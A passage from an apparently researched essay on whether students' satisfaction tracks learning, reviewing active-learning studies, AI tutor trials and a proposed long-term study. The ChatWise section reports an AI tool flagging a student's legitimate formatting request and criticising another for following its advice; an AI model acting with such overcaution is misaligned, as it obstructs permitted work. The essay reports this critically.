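In the randomised trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, however, students felt they had learned more from the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people with a degree and a year of medical school may be better at judging their own learning. In *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge*, Allen and Baughman (2016) randomly assigned tutorial groups either to take part in an experiment and analyse their own data or just to hear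 about it and analyse ready-made data. Among the 39 students who filled in the questionnaire, those who took part in the experiment had more knowledge and confidence than the others but were not more satisfied.

A larger comparison of ordinary courses, *Instructor facilitation mediates students' negative perceptions of active learning instruction*, looks more like the Harvard result. In classes with a lot of group activity, 67.5% of students felt they had learned a great deal, compared with 77% in classes with little. The classes may also have differed in other ways. These studies give teachers good reason to distrust students' ratings as a measure of learning, but no reason to assume that whatever students dislike is good for them.

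### What students say once they know

At the end of each interview, Deslauriers and colleagues showed the student the experiment's results and asked whether seeing them would affect how they studied. Fourteen of the 17 students said it would. This is close to asking for an informed preference, because the students had tried both methods and now knew which had taught them more. But the students were talking to researchers who had just shown them the "right" answer, and nobody reports checking whether they later studied differently. A student can also decide to study harder without being glad that a teacher made them work in groups.

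The researchers also tried informing students at the start of another physics course, where the instructor gave a 20-minute talk about the evidence for active learning and why a smooth lecture can mislead people about how much they have learned. At the end of the semester, over 65% of students said they felt much more positive about the effectiveness of active learning, and 75% said the talk had helped. But the talk was meant to persuade them, and no comparison group took the course without it, so we can't separate its effect from that of a whole semester's experience. Deslauriers told Harvard's news site that overall course evaluations went up in all the Harvard courses his team had converted to active learning, which suggests that the dislike is often temporary.

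A semester is still much shorter than the period of Dworkin's wager, which is settled only when the child has grown up. Some surveys ask graduates years later whether they would choose the same subject again, but the answers are weak evidence of how well they were taught. Suppose 40% of history graduates regret their subject and only 20% of engineering graduates do. The history graduates may be thinking about their salaries, or comparing history with an imagined engineering degree that leaves out the difficult courses. And since people choose their subjects, the history graduates might have regretted engineering even more.

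A lottery for places on an oversubscribed course would give better evidence, because the winners and losers would have been similar at the start. Researchers could then ask both groups about regret ten years later. Even so, the engineers might be content partly because engineering had shaped what they cared about.

Teachers can get another kind of evidence much sooner by letting students make binding choices about their work. Suppose a course allows students to hand in all three essays on the last day of term, or to commit to earlier deadlines with a penalty for missing them. Students can hand essays in early without committing, so a student who accepts the risk of a penalty probably expects to put the work off and wants someone to stop her. That is good evidence that she endorses the deadlines, unless she is trying to look keen. It is much weaker evidence of what she wants to learn. A student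 who doesn't commit may be well organised, or may wrongly think she is.

### A tutor that gives answers and a tutor that gives hints

The gap between liking and learning matters more with AI tutors, because a chatbot can remove nearly all the effort from an exercise. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested two tutors with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. Both used GPT-4, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old.

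The experiment ran for four 90-minute sessions in the autumn of 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and students practised and then took an exam without any help. The exam problems closely matched the practice problems. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had "GPT Base", which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third set had "GPT Tutor", whose hidden instructions contained the correct solutions and common mistakes for each problem, and directed it to give hints without revealing the answer.

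The table gives approximate average scores out of 100, found by adding each tutor's estimated effect to the score of the classes without AI.

| What students had during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 28.4 + 13.7 = 42.1 | 32.1 − 5.4 = 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 28.4 + 36.1 = 64.5 | 32.1 − 0.4 = 31.7 |

GPT Base improved practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor improved practice scores by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam scores. Students who used GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they would have without it. A developer who relied on what students said would have concluded that GPT Base did no harm and that GPT Tutor improved exam scores.

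The message students most often sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?" According to the study's working paper, the model answered that question correctly only 51% of the time. Its errors don't seem to explain the poor exam results, because students did about as badly on exam problems when the model had been reliable on the matching practice problem. Bastani and colleagues concluded that the main problem was that students used the chatbot as a crutch. If they are right, a model that never makes mistakes wouldn't solve the problem, and students might rely on it even more.

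Practice scores counted towards students' final grades, so copying an answer made some sense. Some students may have wanted the marks and got them by copying, so their decisions don't necessarily show a lack of self-control.

On reflection, a student who wanted to be able to do the maths alone would presumably reject GPT Base after seeing the exam results. The choice between GPT Tutor and a textbook is less clear, because both led to the same exam score. What the student would endorse might then depend on which they disliked less.

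### Newer trials

Later experiments don't support a rule that AI tutors should always hold back help. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of trials since 2023, describes one in which students with either ChatGPT or a specialised tutor called Iris did better on an exercise than students without AI, but learned no more. In another, students with unrestricted access to an AI tutor scored 0.34 standard deviations higher on an unaided exam than students without AI. Students with restricted access scored only 0.13 higher, a difference that could have been chance. Restricting a tutor may make learning feel more serious without making it more effective.

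AI help may also affect students' willingness to keep trying. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites three experiments by Liu and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance in maths and reading, but made them less persistent and less successful when they then worked alone. Someone might be happy to forget how to factorise a quadratic but unhappy to find that they now give up sooner, and an exam on quadratics wouldn't distinguish between the two losses.

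Well-designed AI tutors can teach as well as people do. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Human tutors checked every message before the AI sent it, and approved 76.4% with trivial edits or none. Pupils tutored this way did at least as well as those who chatted with a human tutor. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI and human tutoring led to equivalent improvements on questions from the GRE, an American test for graduate school applicants. KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* describes a small experiment in which undergraduates learned more than twice as much from an AI tutor in their dorms as they did in class.

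In the largest recent trial, teachers designed the AI. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. The researchers randomly assigned classes to start using their instructor's design immediately or a term later. Some instructors built tutors for exam practice, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem or explain their reasoning before the AI gave an answer.

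Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations when the researchers analysed whole classes and by 0.32 when they analysed individual students. Satisfaction, measured by ordinary course evaluations, didn't detectably change. The best estimate was a fall of about 0.1, and plausible values ranged from a fall of 0.3 to a rise of 0.1. A university would have had no reason to continue the project if it had looked only at course evaluations.

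When asked about the AI itself, about 16 times as many students said that it had improved their education as said that it had made it worse. But only 2,019 of the 4,898 students in these classes answered the survey, and they may have been the keener ones. Among the 1,414 who wrote about what they valued most, 49.2% mentioned practice and exam preparation, while 2.0% mentioned help with critical thinking. One of the latter liked getting hints instead of answers. So the feature that most instructors chose, making students think before they see the answer, may have helped a lot even though few students praised it, but the trial was too small to show which features raised the scores.

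### Asking students to reflect before they get help

An AI tutor could try to bring out students' reflective preferences by asking them to reflect. Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, tested a modest version of this in an online programming course at the University of Michigan. Students could request a debugging hint written by GPT-4, and many first saw a question about their own work, which they could leave unanswered.

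In the first trial, 33 students used the hints. Some saw a reflection question before the hint, some after it, and some not at all. Students rated 54% of hints as helpful when the question came first and 61% when there was no question, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The second trial had 64 students. Half of the conditions used an open prompt, which asked only what the bug might be. The directed prompt also asked how the bug affected the program and how to fix it. Students who got the directed prompt wrote more about possible fixes and rated the hints as less helpful, and both differences were statistically significant. They were no more likely to solve the problem on their next attempt.

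Choi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reflection and satisfaction, and warn against training educational AI simply to please its users, since ratings reflect what students approve of at the time. Their warning is sensible, but this experiment supports only part of it. The directed prompt explicitly asked for a way to fix the bug, so it isn't surprising that students wrote about one. The satisfaction test also used 381 ratings from at most 64 people, so a few dissatisfied students who asked for many hints could have had a large effect. Most importantly, the researchers didn't show that the extra reflection led to more learning, so the students who found it annoying may have been right to object.

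Reflecting on a bug is also different from reflecting on what you want. A tutor could repeatedly ask "how would you fix this?" without finding out whether the student would rather become a good programmer or just finish the degree. It would have to ask about her goals separately, and probably not when her code has just stopped working.

### Who decides what a student hands over

Some students object when an AI tries to protect their learning. For *The Paradox of Agency-Preserving AI*, Fan, Wong and colleagues (2026) held a workshop in spring 2026 with 18 graduate students. The students worked on a programming or writing task, first with ChatGPT alone and then with ChatWise, a browser extension that comments on students' requests to ChatGPT and encourages them to think for themselves.

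Several students liked being interrupted. One said it helped them "snap out of autopilot mode", and another took it as a reminder to try the problem with their own knowledge first. But students tended to ignore the advice when they wanted complete code, a full draft, or a small change to wording or format.

These requests can mean very different things, but an AI that checks for laziness may treat them alike. One student had already solved the programming problem and wanted ChatGPT to fix a minor formatting error, but ChatWise still showed a red warning about asking for direct help. Another student followed ChatWise's advice to break a problem into smaller steps, and it then criticised the student for asking about those steps.

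Fan and colleagues distinguish control over the task, over one's own thinking, and over the conversation with the AI. ChatWise might strengthen a student's control over her thinking by making her pause before she copies an answer. It also takes away some of her control over the conversation, because ChatWise decides when she should pause. The students' designs included ways to dismiss the advice, reply to it, adjust how detailed it was, and tell the system how experienced they were.

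This was a small workshop with people who had studied AI and design, so we can't infer from it how most teenagers would react, and it didn't test what anyone learned. It does show a practical problem with predicting reflective preferences from behaviour. A student who asks for finished code may be avoiding work she wants to learn to do, or she may already know how to do it and be saving time. The student often knows which it is. An AI tutor that asked "Is this something you want to be able to do yourself?" and remembered the answer would avoid many wrong guesses, though a tired student might give whatever answer gets her the code.

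### GPT-5.1's views on education

Alternatively, AI models might already have good ideas about education and be able to judge what learners would endorse without asking them. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) measured the preferences of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from November 2025, and compared them with those of human experts.

The project started with a workshop where ten experts developed 48 principles for AI in education. A panel of 23 then rated how important each principle was. Autenrieth wrote three scenarios for every principle: one that followed it, one that was neutral and one that went against it. For instance, an AI might show a learner several examples and ask what pattern they notice, or it might explain the rule straight away. The resulting 144 scenarios make 10,296 possible pairs. GPT-5.1 chose between the scenarios in each pair ten times, making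 102,960 choices in all.

Its choices were almost always consistent. Among 10,000 randomly selected sets of three scenarios, only 22 produced circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, so 99.78% of the sets were consistent. Random choices would be consistent in 75% of sets, because three comparisons have eight possible outcomes and two of those are circular.

GPT-5.1 largely agreed with the experts where they agreed with each other, such as on encouraging critical thinking and treating mistakes as a chance to learn. The experts disagreed most about emotions. In the final round, 17 experts considered what an AI should do when a learner is stressed. One wanted the AI to provide emotional support directly, eight wanted it to notice the stress and refer the learner to a person, and eight thought either could be right depending on the situation. The model, by contrast,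 chose scenarios from the emotional category in 60% of comparisons, more than from any other category.

That percentage is a rough measure because each category also contains scenarios that go against that category's principles. Autenrieth tested only one model, in German. A choice between two short descriptions may not predict how the model would treat a frustrated child.

Even without those problems, consistency wouldn't show whether the preferences are good or whose they are. If we reversed every choice GPT-5.1 made, the scenario it ranked lowest, presenting Western culture as superior, would rank highest. The model would also choose sorting learners by cultural background over exploring their unusual ideas. Its choices would still be 99.78% consistent.

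Autenrieth asked GPT-5.1 which scenario it would prefer, not what a particular learner would want, and didn't ask any learners. Real learners often have muddled preferences. The statistics student may want her tutor to refuse to give her answers and also be furious when it does. An accurate model of her would have to include that conflict, which a perfectly consistent set of preferences would leave out.

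An AI tutor could also agree with the experts and still misjudge what a student would endorse. When the experts ranked four general approaches to education, none put the achievement-focused one first and 81.8% put it last. They may be right about schools in general, but some students care a lot about their marks and would still care after thinking it over. A tutor that adopted the experts' view might keep steering such a student towards open-ended exploration two days before an exam she needs to pass.

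### How to measure reflective preferences directly

A better study would ask learners what they want before a course, teach them in different ways, inform them about the results, and ask them again years later. Suppose 1,000 students are about to take introductory statistics, and a lottery gives half of them an AI tutor that answers any question and half a tutor that gives only hints. The researchers could proceed like this:

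1. Before the course, ask students what they want from it and how they would want a tutor to respond when they are stuck the night before a deadline. Let everyone try both tutors for an hour, and ask them to predict which they will be glad to have had.
2. Ask their teachers, and an AI that has read their answers, to make the same prediction about each student.
3. During the course, record what students enjoy and dislike each week, so that nobody has to rely on memory later. Test what they have learned without AI at the end of the course and again a year later.
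4. Tell students how both groups did, including how much time they spent and how many were miserable. Vary the order of the facts, which mattered so much for Ana.
5. After one year and again after five, ask every student to rate both tutors and explain the ratings.

Comparing the two groups would show how much of their approval came from the teaching itself. Here are two results the study might produce, with ratings out of 100:

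| Group | Rates the hints tutor | Rates the answers tutor | Preference for hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result 1: taught with hints | 80 | 45 | +35 |
| Result 1: taught with answers | 70 | 50 | +20 |
| Result 2: taught with hints | 80 | 45 | +35 |
| Result 2: taught with answers | 45 | 80 | −35 |

The students who had the hints tutor feel the same in both cases, so a survey of that group alone couldn't distinguish the two results. In the first result, both groups prefer hints, by an average of (35 + 20) / 2 = 27.5 points, and the type of teaching moves each group only 7.5 points from that average. Even students who never had the hints tutor wish they had, which is good evidence that these learners would endorse hints. In the second result, the average preference is (35 − 35) / 2 = 0 and each group approves of what it got, so a teacher would need some other reason to choose.

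The predictions would show whether teachers and AI tutors can tell what individual learners would endorse. As with patients' surrogates, a high score can mislead. If 70% of students end up preferring hints, a teacher who gets 72% right knows hardly anything about individual students. If the students' own predictions were more accurate than the teacher's or the AI's, the best method would be to ask them.

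Keeping in touch with people for five years is difficult, and those who hated the course may not reply. If 600 of the 1,000 students answered and 80% of them (480 people) approved of how they were taught, but none of the other 400 did, the true approval rate would be 48%. Researchers would need to work hard to find the people who had stopped answering. They also couldn't study every question this way, because it would be unethical to choose six-year-olds at random to practise the cello for three hours a day.

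An easier first step would be to follow up with students from an earlier trial. Li and colleagues' control classes had to wait a term for the AI, so many of their first students presumably finished the course without it. In 2031, someone could write to these students and to those who had the AI, show them the exam results, and ask which version of the course they would choose. The students who never used the AI would need a chance to try it first.
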